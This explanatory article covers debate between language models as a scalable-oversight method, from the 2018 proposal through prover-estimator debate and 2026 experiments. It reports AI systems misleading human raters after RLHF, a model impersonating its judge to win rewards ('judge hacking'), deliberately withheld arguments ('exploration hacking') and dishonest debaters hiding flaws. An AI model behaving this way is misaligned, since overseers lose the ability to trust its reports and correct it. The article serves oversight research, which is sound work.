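# Debate between language models: whether it yields reliable judgements, and what its communication costs

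## What is debate between language models, and what is it for?

Debate between language models is a group of methods in which two or more AI systems argue for different answers to a question, or criticise one another's answers, until a judge or a vote decides the answer. A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue a piece of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models.

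In an invented example, a tenant eight months into a lease wants to know whether she may leave early. The friend who will decide has not read the sixty-page lease, but two language models have. In the first round, one model argues that she may leave because clause 14 lets any tenant leave with two months' notice. The other argues that she may not because clause 31 suspends clause 14 for the first year. In the second round, the first model replies that clause 31 covers only business premises. The second responds that clause 2 counts any flat with a registered workshop as business premises, and that the lease's first page registers one. The friend looks up the four passages, finds them as described, and rules that the tenant must stay.

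The two models are called *debaters*, and the friend is the *judge*. A *round* is an exchange in which each participant speaks once, and a *rebuttal* is a reply to the other side's criticism. The friend has read perhaps one page out of sixty. But if the second debater had overlooked clause 31, the friend would have checked clause 14, found it as quoted, and ruled the other way with just as much confidence.

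### Rating answers that the rater cannot check

Developers of language models are in the friend's position many thousands of times. They train models partly by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that outputs with high scores become more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. People rate a sample of the model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to imitate those ratings, and the developers then adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second. The scores therefore measure whether a person, usually a hurried one, would think an answer is correct, rather than whether it is correct.

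Wen and colleagues tested how much that difference matters. They trained small models, far weaker than those of 2026, on reading questions and programming problems, and asked people to check the outputs from before and after training. After training, raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. The raters' error rate on programming rose from 31.3 to 45.7 percent. On reading questions with two possible answers, it rose from 42.9 to 58.5 percent under one of the two reward models, which is worse than chance. The conditions were harsh. Raters had three minutes for a passage of nearly four thousand words, and the programming reward used only the two easiest tests for each program, to imitate the few simple tests that raters tended to write. The sizes of these effects are therefore specific to that set-up, but their direction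 is harder to explain away, since nobody had instructed the models to mislead.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces human raters with a language model. This makes ratings plentiful, but the model has weaknesses of its own. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used RLAIF to train a Google model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. By 30 percent of the way through training, the model was impersonating the judge or a critic in about 90 percent of its answers, and these answers earned high rewards even when they were wrong. Winning verdicts by exploiting the judge's errors is called *judge hacking*.

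As language models improve, their output becomes harder for people to rate. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Cognitive Science* gives the example of raters who cannot tell from reading a piece of code whether it will run. *Scalable oversight* is the problem of rewarding the right behaviour once people can no longer judge it efficiently. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as one answer in *AI safety via debate* (2018). As *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) presents the idea, a second system of superhuman ability points out the flaws in the first one's output, so that a person only has to recognise the flaws rather than find them.

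### Two practices with one name

In *judged debate*, as in the lease example, models argue before a judge, who decides which answer is right. The two sides can have different roles. In many recent protocols, a *proposer* gives an answer and a *critic* assesses or attacks it.

In *multi-agent debate*, the result is the answer the models agree on, without a judge. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) gave the method its standard form. Several copies of a model answer a question independently. Each copy then receives the others' answers and writes a new one, and this step repeats for a fixed number of rounds. In one example, the copies must count the gems in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy makes an algebra mistake and answers 225.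 The other gets 140 rubies, 280 emeralds and the correct total of 595. After reading that solution, the first copy changes its answer to 560, and a round later to 595. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Du and colleagues found the models rather "agreeable". Prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

| | Judged debate | Multi-agent debate |
|---|---|---|
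| Who speaks | Usually two models: opposing debaters, or a proposer and a critic | Several models, each with an answer of its own |
| Who decides | A judge, human or model, often less capable than the debaters | A vote or consensus, usually with no judge |
| What researchers measure | How often the verdict is correct; in training, also how often the answers are | How often the final answer is correct |
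| What it is for | Supervising a model that is stronger than its supervisor | Getting more accurate answers |

The term "debate" is used less consistently than the table suggests. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies of multi-agent debate and found no accepted definition. Du's group expects the models to reach a common answer, another early paper does not require consensus, and a third has a judge manage the exchange. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) lists a judge, majority voting and consensus among the usual ways to end a debate. The two practices are therefore better distinguished by what the judge represents than by whether there is one. In a system built for accuracy, the judge is one more component, and the designer can use the strongest model available. In oversight research, the judge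 represents the supervisor, and the main difficulty is that the supervisor is weak. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) makes roughly the same distinction, since it examines the accuracy of a weak judge rather than one as strong as the debaters.

### Debate for an answer, debate for training

The lease and treasure-chest debates both take place at *answer time*, meaning that someone has a question, runs a debate on it, and uses the outcome. Debate can instead be used during training, to supply the scores for reinforcement learning, which was the purpose of the 2018 proposal.

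In the training set-up that Kenton and colleagues used in 2026, for example, a model acts as proposer and writes a solution to a mathematics problem. The same model, under a different prompt, acts as critic and writes a critique of that solution. A weaker judge model reads both and decides whether the solution's final answer is right, repeating the judgement eight times to reduce the effect of chance. If *r* is the share of votes for the proposer, the proposer receives *r* as its reward and the critic receives 1 − *r*; with six votes out of eight, that is 0.75 and 0.25. The training algorithm then adjusts the model in both roles, leaving the judge unchanged, and the cycle starts again with another problem.

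A system trained through debate can answer without debating once training is over, as Irving and colleagues noted in 2018. Debate in training therefore adds computation only during development, whereas debate at answer time adds it to every question. Kenton's team needed more training steps with debate than without it.

Evidence about one use does not automatically apply to the other. Most experiments run debates between models that have never trained on a judge's verdicts, because that takes far fewer resources, and treat the result as a proxy for training. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged in their 2024 study that, in theory, supervision is only sure to be accurate after the debaters have converged in training. An untrained debater may argue the truth clumsily, but it has also had no practice in fooling the particular judge, so these experiments could underestimate or overestimate how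 accurate the judge would be after training.

### Compared with what?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that people reached the right verdict 57.6 percent of the time after reading debates, up from 41.3 percent before, on topics where about half of them started from a false belief. Measuring the benefit of debate requires knowing how well judges do without it, so the first comparison case is the *judge alone*, who answers with no help. How hard the judge alone is to beat depends on the test. Many experiments use *hidden information*, a design in which the debaters can read a source that the judge cannot. A judge alone is then often close to guessing, and almost any honest quotation from the source will help.

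In *consultancy*, a single model, the consultant, argues for an answer to the judge, who can usually question it. In the standard version, experimenters assign the consultant the correct answer half the time and a wrong one the other half. Kenton et al. (2024) describe this version as a worst case of RLHF, in which the feedback does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and concede that it is probably an easy baseline to beat. In *open consultancy*, the model argues for the answer it would give anyway. This is closer to ordinary life. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy.

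The choice between forced sides and open consultancy changes what a judge's score means. A judge that believes whatever the consultant argues is right half the time under forced sides. Under open consultancy, the same judge scores 80 percent if the consultant is right on 80 percent of questions, even though the judge has provided no supervision. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, use open consultancy, so they grade judges with a measure that gives equal weight to spotting right answers and spotting wrong ones.

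Multi-agent debate needs to be compared with other methods. One is a *single answer* from one model. A more informative comparison is a *majority vote*, the most common of several answers that models produce independently. When all the answers come from one model, researchers also call this *self-consistency*. Du and colleagues found that a single answer was correct on 77 percent of grade-school mathematics problems, a majority vote on 81 percent and debate on 85 percent, each with a margin of about four points. Half of the apparent gain therefore came from asking several times. On plain arithmetic, the figures were 67, 69 and 81.8 percent, so most of the gain appeared only with debate, which also took more computation than the vote.

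Comparisons with the baselines use two measures. *Judge accuracy* is how often the judge's verdict is correct. *Answer accuracy* is how often the answer from a proposer or a group of models is correct. Suppose a proposer answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. A judge alone accepts 55 of the right answers and rejects 15 of the 40 wrong ones, so 70 verdicts are correct. When a critic joins, the judge accepts the same 55 right answers but rejects 30 of the wrong ones. Judge accuracy rises from 70 to 85 percent, while answer accuracy stays at 60 percent because the proposer's answers have not changed. The main comparisons by Elasky and colleagues have this form.

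Suppose instead that training lifts the proposer to 80 right answers, while the critic learns to attack everything. Under these attacks, the judge accepts only 56 of the 80 right answers and rejects 14 of the 20 wrong ones. It gives 70 correct verdicts, no more than it gave alone at the start, although the answers have improved by 20 points. Whether this is a success depends on the purpose of the debate. A user of the finished model will mostly care about the answers, but better answers will not much reassure a supervisor who has to rely on the verdict.

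Achieving either kind of accuracy uses *tokens*, the fragments of text that models read and write. A token is about three quarters of an English word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Customers pay for the tokens a model reads and writes, including hidden reasoning that never appears in the answer. The *context window* is all the text a model can refer to while it writes, including its own response, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of a million tokens, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, so a debate of a few pages easily fits. But the participants usually reread the earlier speeches in every round, and customers pay for those tokens each time. A fair test therefore uses *matched compute*, the same budget for each method, and specifies whether that budget counts calls to a model,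 tokens written, or all tokens read and written.

One objection to debate is its cost. Each round adds text that one model must write and the others must read, when the same money could buy more independent answers or one better judge. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small models decide whether an answer is right. No debate did better than its strongest member working alone, and the best vote among three judges beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points while using three times the computation.

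## How is arguing meant to expose errors that a judge would miss?

The case for having a second model argue rests on a conjecture by Irving and colleagues in 2018 that, in a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If they are right, a judge who could not have found a mistake alone will still hear of it, because one of the debaters gains by pointing it out.

### The game

Each debater states an answer, and the two then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from helping the other fool the judge.

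Irving and colleagues planned to train the debaters by self-play, in which one model plays both sides and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour wins. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned Go and chess this way. Self-play keeps the two sides equally strong, which matters because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent could not refute.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a judge asking where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska, the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The first debater replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Now Alaska looks better, until the second debater points out that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may have felt sure after any of these statements, and would sometimes have been wrong. The debate should therefore continue until one side has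 no further argument that it expects to change the judge's mind.

Suppose the first debater, after proposing Alaska, had answered the Bali proposal with "Wait, no, Hawaii!" That debater should lose, even if Hawaii is the best choice, because Bali was a sufficient objection to Alaska. Training on this loss encourages the model to open with Hawaii next time.

The reasoning behind debate assumes that the judge can correctly assess the final statement, and works backwards from there. The debater who speaks just before that statement can work out which statements would survive a reply, and will make one of those if any exists. The debater before that can anticipate this choice, and so on back to the opening answers. Under best play, an answer wins only if every objection to it has a reply that itself holds up. If true answers have this property and false ones lack it, the best opening move is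 to tell the truth. That condition is a conjecture, while the rest of the reasoning follows from the rules.

The same reasoning explains why the judge can read so little. The possible statements, objections and replies form a tree with far too many branches for anyone to read, and the full reason for the right answer may be spread across all of it. A debate follows only one path from the root to a tip, but each debater chooses its statements with the rest of the tree in mind. If there had been a worse problem with Bali than the passport, the first debater would have raised that instead. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* compares this to Go, where a single game between strong players is evidence about which of them is better, although it covers only one sequence of moves. A novice who could not evaluate any of those moves can still count the score at the end.

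A single line of argument can settle a debate only if one unanswered flaw is enough to lose it. Human debating competitions instead penalise speakers who leave any of their opponent's arguments unanswered. Irving and colleagues suspected that judges might find the single-flaw rule unnatural. Someone who has heard a moving argument and a weak one may still believe the conclusion after the weak one is refuted.

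### One wrong number among 1,024

Suppose a charity's ledger lists 1,024 donations that total £500,000, but a proposer claims the total is £500,300. The judge has time for about a dozen small checks.

A critic disputes the total, so the proposer must give separate subtotals for the first 512 donations and the last 512. The true subtotals are £240,000 and £260,000, but the judge checks that the proposer's figures add up to £500,300, so at least one of them must be false. If the proposer gives £240,000 and £260,300, the critic picks the second half. The proposer then splits it into two groups of 256, and at least one of the new subtotals must also be false. The critic and proposer keep halving the disputed group in this way. After the tenth split, the proposer must claim that donation number 803 was £350, and the judge checks the ledger and finds that it was £50.

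The judge has done ten additions and looked up one number, instead of adding all 1,024. A ledger twice as long would need only one more split, and a ledger of about a million donations would need twenty. If the proposer is honest, all its subtotals are true, so the last number matches the ledger whichever halves the critic picks.

To know which half is wrong, the critic must still add up 512 numbers, then 256, then 128, and so on, about as many in total as the judge would have had to add alone. Debate moves the work from the judge to a model, which is worthwhile only where the judge's time or ability is the scarce resource.

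The subtotals are essential, as debates without them show. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analysed a simple game in which each statement reveals only one basic fact. They proved that a debate of *N* rounds gets the right answer under best play if the answer depends on at most *N* facts. If it depends on one more, the result can be as wrong as possible. Under these rules, the dispute about the ledger could take 1,024 rounds.

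Kovařík and Carey also showed how such debates go wrong. To prove that twenty conditions all hold, an honest debater has to reveal twenty facts, while the opponent need only avoid revealing them. A dishonest debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that takes the other side a round to rebut, and then raising another. And on some questions the next fact can always reverse the answer, so the judge keeps siding with whoever spoke last. They suggest swapping the order of speaking as a check. If that changes the debaters' rewards much, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth.

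Broader claims help expose errors because a debater must stand by them later. Irving and colleagues tried this informally with people, who argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could reveal a single pixel. An honest debater might say that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The liar must then explain the green, perhaps as a blade of grass. But then there should also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and revealing one pixel there can settle the matter. The honest player tended to win, so the organisers usually slowed the judge's questions to give the liar a fair chance.

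### From NP to PSPACE

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory problems require as they grow, to describe how far debate could extend a judge's abilities. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They then asked which yes-or-no questions this judge could decide with different kinds of help.

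| What the judge reads | The answer is yes when... | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | the judge accepts it | P |
| One argument | there exists an argument that the judge accepts | NP |
| An argument and a reply | there exists an argument such that, for every reply, the judge accepts | Second level of the "polynomial hierarchy" |
| A number of rounds that grows with the question | there exists an argument such that, for every reply, there exists a further argument such that, for every further reply... the judge accepts | PSPACE |

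NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check, however hard they are to find. For example, anyone can confirm that a finished school timetable has no clashes. NP is the limit of what a judge can decide by directly checking one model's work. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves, and counting the prime numbers below some enormous number. Debaters can settle the prime count by the halving method from the ledger, and the judge tests only a single number at the end.

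"There exists" marks the turns of the debater arguing for yes, who needs only one good move, and "for every" marks the opponent's turns, because a winning strategy has to work against anything the opponent says. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) states the condition for both sides, with the debater for no speaking first. If the true answer is yes, then for every opening there exists a reply, and so on through the later turns, such that the judge decides yes. If the true answer is no, there exists an opening such that for every reply, and so on, the judge decides no. Exactly one of these conditions always holds, so exactly one debater can force a win.

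Brown-Cohen and colleagues mainly study how little of a debate the judge must read, but they include a small game that shows how the debaters alternate. The debaters disagree about whether a long statement, built from yes-or-no facts joined by ANDs and ORs, is true. An AND is false if any of its parts is false, so the debater who says it is false points to a part they say is false. If that part is an OR, it is true if any of its own parts is true, so the other debater points to one they say is true. They take turns until they reach a single fact, which the judge looks up.

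The mathematics behind debate predates AI safety research. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of all-powerful provers persuading a limited checker to 1981 work on "alternating Turing machines". In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested that a person could be the checker and a trained model the prover. This analogy is loose, because their theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge whose program never errs. They said they did not expect practical systems to solve all of PSPACE.

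The PSPACE result also leaves out learning. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that a winning strategy can exist without any training process finding it. They add that an AI system's advantage over people probably lies less in raw computation than in facts it has learned about the world, which the result does not address. This seems the most serious gap, because Irving's group proposed debate as a way to train models.

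Lechner and colleagues show that debate training can fail even in tiny examples. A critic facing a flawless proposer loses every round whatever it says, so in the worst case a reward for winning does not distinguish a good critic from a useless one. In one constructed case, debaters trained with this reward answer wrongly at least a quarter of the time on average, however long they play. Grading the critic only on rounds it could have won reduces the expected total number of mistakes to at most 1.5. In another constructed case, opposed debaters can be wrong half the time even with the better grading, while two that cooperate to learn what the judge accepts make at most one mistake. These cases prove only that such failures are possible, and nobody knows how often real training resembles them, but they undercut the assumption that opposition is always the best arrangement.

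### Testing the idea on images

Irving and colleagues included one experiment in the 2018 proposal, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a small image classifier as the judge. They trained the judge to recognise digits from a few bright pixels chosen at random. It was right 59.4 percent of the time with six pixels and 48.2 percent with four. Two debaters then saw the whole image and took turns revealing real pixels to the judge. One had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge decided which of the two digits fitted the pixels better.

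The honest debater won 88.9 percent of these games with six pixels and 85.2 percent with four. Irving and colleagues explain the gain by saying that an image probably contains more pixels that convincingly demonstrate the truth than pixels that support a lie. When the liar did not have to commit to a wrong digit in advance and could win by leading the judge to any of them, the honest debater's success rate fell to 74.4 percent with six pixels and 59.7 percent with four. This is consistent with the ledger example, where the proposer loses because it cannot revise its earlier figures.

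The main comparison is a little uneven. The judge's starting accuracy comes from choosing among ten digits, whereas in the debate it chose between two, although the liar could use the best of nine possible lies. The debaters were also not trained; a search program chose their pixels by trying thousands of continuations against the judge. The experiment therefore approximates best play and does not test whether training would reach it. Most importantly, the baseline was random evidence, and a single adviser choosing helpful pixels might have done just as well as the debate.

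A set of image experiments provided that comparison in August 2026. The experimenters divided each image into 36 cells and showed the judge four. In consultancy, one model named what the image showed and chose all four cells. In debate, a proposer named what the image showed and chose two cells, and a critic chose the other two. They either took one turn each or alternated cell by cell. Besides digits, the images included clothing and small colour photographs.

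When the judge was trained only on random cells, as in 2018, the proposer in a debate was right more often than the consultant on every set of images, by 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points when the models searched at full strength. On digits that the experimenters had altered to remove the simplest statistical differences, the consultant was right 72.0 percent of the time and the proposer 93.0 percent. The consultant had found rare combinations of cells that made the judge confidently wrong, a small-scale example of judge hacking, which the critic's choices made harder in debate.

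The experimenters found a simpler way to get the same protection, which was to average the judge's opinion over every possible choice of four cells, with nobody selecting evidence. This gave the right answer for 94.7 percent of the altered digits, and debate beat averaging by at most 2.9 points on any set of images. On ordinary digits, the judge scored 60.6 percent from one random choice of cells, close to the 2018 starting point of 59.4 percent, and averaging raised this to 93.5 percent. Much of the 2018 improvement from 59.4 to 88.9 percent might therefore have been possible without a debate.

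The experimenters then trained the judge on each method's evidence, so that it could learn to account for how the models chose their cells. Every method could examine the same number of possible selections, 1,296 per image. Under these conditions, debate had little or no advantage. On ordinary digits, with a judge that could see the proposed answer, consultancy reached 94.4 percent, while debate reached 93.4 to 94.1 percent with one turn each and only 88 to 89 percent with two turns each. Elsewhere debate was ahead by a point at most. Hiding which side had revealed which cell made little difference, so the judge apparently benefited little from the opposition between the two sides.

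In one variant, the critic also named a digit, the reward depended on whose digit the judge found more likely, and the judge could see only the cells. This failed because the proposer and critic often named the same digit, which fixed the reward at zero and gave neither any reason to show useful evidence. The proposer's answers were still right about 89 to 94 percent of the time, but the judge's own accuracy fell to about 58 percent, no better than with random cells. The 2018 rules also allow debaters to agree, which can leave the judge without useful evidence.

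The 2018 experiment is weak support for the theory because its result has a simpler explanation, which is that a critic made a naive judge harder to exploit. This does not refute the argument from the ledger, because four patches of a picture contain no subtotals and no chain of claims to follow, and the judge lacked evidence rather than the ability to reason about it.

### What has to be true for the argument to work

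The judge must correctly answer the small question at the end of the debate. This is easy when the answer can be checked in a ledger, but harder when people must weigh an argument, because they tend to rate it by whether they already believe its conclusion. Irving and colleagues also worried that two debaters might take for granted a premise that the judge rejects, so that the debate never reaches the point the judge disputes. Irving and Askell suggested in 2019 that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes up this idea.

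Researchers disagree about how much judge error debate can tolerate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* treats only systematic mistakes by judges as a problem, because random ones should cancel out over training. Lechner and colleagues show that if debaters can learn a task with at most *d* mistakes when the judge is perfect, there are cases where *k* wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to *k* times *d*. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, the number is closer to *k*.

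The question must also be divisible into parts that someone can check. An experienced researcher may know that a project will fail without being able to say why, and a debater with that kind of knowledge has no smaller claims to support the conclusion. Conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence are difficult to debate for a similar reason. Debaters can state how confident they are in each piece, so that the critic attacks only overconfidence, but Irving and colleagues thought this would need testing because people judge probabilities badly.

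Training also has to reach near-optimal play and stay there. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters become honest and lose their skill at refuting lies for lack of practice, so the first to lie again wins. A capable model might also deliberately avoid certain winning arguments so that training never reinforces them. The safety case sketch calls this exploration hacking and acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to rule it out.

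Finally, the honest debater must be able to find the flaw. The critic in the ledger example could do this by adding up every group of donations. If it had to guess which half to choose at each of the ten splits, then against a proposer with a single false entry it would reach that entry in one debate out of 1,024 on average. The 2018 theorem avoids the problem by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Real models don't, so a dishonest debater can produce, with little computation, an argument that its opponent cannot efficiently refute. Li and colleagues call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

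## Can a dishonest debater win by hiding the flaw?

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported testing the 2018 protocol on physics questions, with people as debaters and judges. They fixed several weaknesses in the protocol. For example, debaters used vague words and later claimed whichever meaning suited them, so the rules were changed to allow *cross-examination*, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater that knows nothing of what came after the statement. But they found no fix for the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a long argument contains a false step that neither side can find.

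### One false step in a hundred

Suppose a debater has to defend the false claim that a shop made a profit in March. It picks a related statement that is about as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

- March sales were higher than February's.
- If March sales were higher than February's, the shop made a profit in March.

Together, these claims imply a profit, and exactly one of them is false. If sales rose, the second is false, because there was no profit. If sales did not rise, the first is false and the second is true, because in logic an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. An opponent who knows that the shop lost money, but not what it sold in February, cannot tell which claim to attack. Barnes and Christiano show that a similar trick splits each claim again, giving four claims, of which only one is false. After seven splits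 there are 128 claims, and each looks more than 99 percent likely to be true.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of them false, and the critic can name only one step for the judge to check. The critic can only guess, so on average it exposes the flaw in one debate out of 100, and the dishonest debater wins the other 99. An honest debater with a sound 100-step argument wins all 100, so training would reward the two almost equally. If each step rests on 100 smaller ones and the error is hidden in the same way, the critic finds it once in 10,000 debates.

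The judge cannot solve this by believing a critic who says that some step must be wrong but cannot identify it, because a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument. Being nearly sure of every step does not help either, because if each of 100 steps independently has a 99 percent chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only 37 percent. In one pair of honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the two sides' probabilities for the final claims were never further apart than about 100 and 96 percent, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident to side with the honest debater.

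Prime numbers are a cleaner example. A quick test can show that a number hundreds of digits long is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater can still claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and say that each range contains none. The critic knows that some range does contain a factor, but cannot point to it without factoring the number. No efficient way to do that on ordinary computers is publicly known.

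Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would fool anyone, since a judge could learn that factoring is hard and that failing to find a factor proves little. Their physics arguments contained no similar clue, although nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. They concluded that debate can be trusted only when an argument is short or robust enough that checking random steps would turn up a flaw.

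### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol in which the first debater must write out its entire argument in steps that a person could check. The opponent then picks one step, and the judge checks only that step. An opponent that can predict human verdicts on single steps can find a flaw by going through every step. The honest debater does little more work than solving the problem requires, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument.

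People disagree, so the protocol also allows for verdicts that vary. In one example, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study it considers flawed. It must state what share of people would agree, say 75 percent. If the opponent objects, human raters vote, and the model wins if the result is close enough to 75 percent. This works only if small errors in these estimates cannot add up to change the final answer. *K* measures how sensitive the answer is to such errors, and the number of human judgements needed grows with *K* squared. With *K* equal to 1, the published formula gives about 20 million judgements for the disputed step. Proofs of this kind rarely try to keep constants small, but with a number this large the theorem is far from a usable procedure.

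The larger drawback is that the debater must write out the complete argument. For a piece of software, that would mean documenting how and why every part works. The protocol cannot confirm a model's correct claim if there is no argument for it that humans can check and that is of manageable length.

### Making the critic estimate instead of search

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) returns to debates that explore only part of an argument, but changes the second debater's task. The first debater, the *prover*, gives an answer, and the second, the *estimator*, says how likely it is that the true answer is yes. Each round goes as follows.

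1. The prover splits the current claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
3. The prover picks a subclaim for the next round and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.

In the last round, a human judges whether the remaining claim is true. Suppose the estimator gave it a 70 percent chance of being true and the prover said that was too low. If the claim is true, the prover gains 0.3 and the estimator loses 0.3. If it is false, the prover loses 0.7. If such claims are true 70 percent of the time, the prover's average gain is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7, which is zero. The prover can gain on average only if it has information that the estimate doesn't reflect.

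Earlier rounds use no human judgement. A program randomly marks each subclaim true or false according to the estimator's probabilities, then works out whether the main claim would hold. The prover can bet on the result in the same way, so the estimator loses if its probabilities for the subclaims are inconsistent with its probability for the main claim.

In the 100-step argument, the estimator can say that each step is 99 percent likely to be true and that exactly one is false, so the conclusion fails. These estimates are consistent, and the prover gains nothing from the bets because it cannot pick a step on which 99 percent is a bad estimate. The prover therefore loses when nobody can find the flaw, whereas under the simple rules the critic would lose.

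A dishonest estimator can also give the same figures for a sound 100-step argument. The honest prover knows that every step is true, but whichever step it picks, the estimator is off by only one percentage point and loses only 0.01. Brown-Cohen's group therefore requires arguments to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's probability of being wrong is at most ε, the conclusion's is at most ρ × ε.

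If all 100 steps have to be true, ρ is 100. Suppose instead that a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and that two-thirds do. To overturn the conclusion, a sixth of all the studies would have to fail, which is a quarter of the supporting ones, so ρ is 4. An estimator that claims the drug does not work must then be wrong by at least 25 percentage points about some study, and the prover can win by picking that study. Later rounds have higher stakes, so catching the estimator eventually outweighs the prover's earlier losses.

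The theorem guarantees that an honest prover earns a positive average payoff against any estimator, provided that the prover can find a stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim. The protocol may therefore reject a true claim that rests on an unstable argument. Against a dishonest prover, some estimator can always keep the prover's average payoff low, even if the argument is unstable.

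These guarantees are weaker than they sound. The proof bounds the estimator's extra computation by a factor that includes 2 to the power of 3*q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims in a round. This term is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also shows that a good estimator exists but not how to train one, because its procedure for building the estimator needs the true answers, so nobody could run it. The result holds only on average over many questions, for an estimator that adapts to a prover whose strategy is already fixed. The 2026 revision corrects an error in the definition of stability in the 2025 version's main theorem.

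### Throwing out fragile arguments

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published simpler rules for the same stable arguments. The first debater splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The opponent wins at once if it can show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims. Otherwise it picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

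Suppose the first debater says that a statistical method is sound because two-thirds of the published papers support it, when in fact no majority does. It must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those it counted as support. An opponent who checks one of the supposedly supporting papers at random therefore has at least a one in four chance of exposing the lie. If the debater instead claims the support of 50 papers out of 99, the opponent wins without opening a paper, by pointing out that a single misreported one could reverse the majority.

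The opponent never has to know which subclaim is false. This is the main advance over the 2018 game, in which the critic had to find the error. However, the debate must be repeated, because a single debate can miss the lie. A debate of *d* rounds catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ equal to 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 64, and 192 debates would catch the lie about 95 percent of the time. If each claim had 99 subclaims, checking every claim at the third level instead would mean checking 970,299 claims.

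Li's group also gives a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate does. It holds for each individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. A second theorem shows that if the only way to use human judgement is to ask people questions, no protocol can reliably check such an argument with substantially fewer than ρ to the power *d* questions. Better rules alone will therefore not make it practical to check an argument with 100 indispensable steps, and mathematical proofs normally take this form. For these, the prover-estimator paper suggests using a program that checks formal proofs, and keeping debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

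If random checks are enough, a second debater may not be needed. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful. They construct protocols in which a single model proves its result to a judge who checks a few of the human judgements behind it. This works if a small share of those judgements could be wrong without changing the result. Their method needs a full specification of the computation at the start, whereas debaters can decide how to split a claim as they go. The two approaches therefore cover different problems, but both rely heavily on this robustness, which weakens the case for having an opposing debater.

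### Can models learn to play this way?

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator by having them debate whether a proposed answer to a reading question was right. Both began as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, which is tiny by current standards. Stronger models stood in for the human judge. Guan and Hou trained the estimator on its Brier score, the squared difference between the probability it gave and the outcome, and the prover by reinforcement learning.

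Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Models with three and eight billion parameters showed no clear progress either. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims drifted from the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator assigned everything a probability near 50 percent even though it had access to the passage. These failures violate the theory's assumptions that arguments are stable and estimates are well calibrated.

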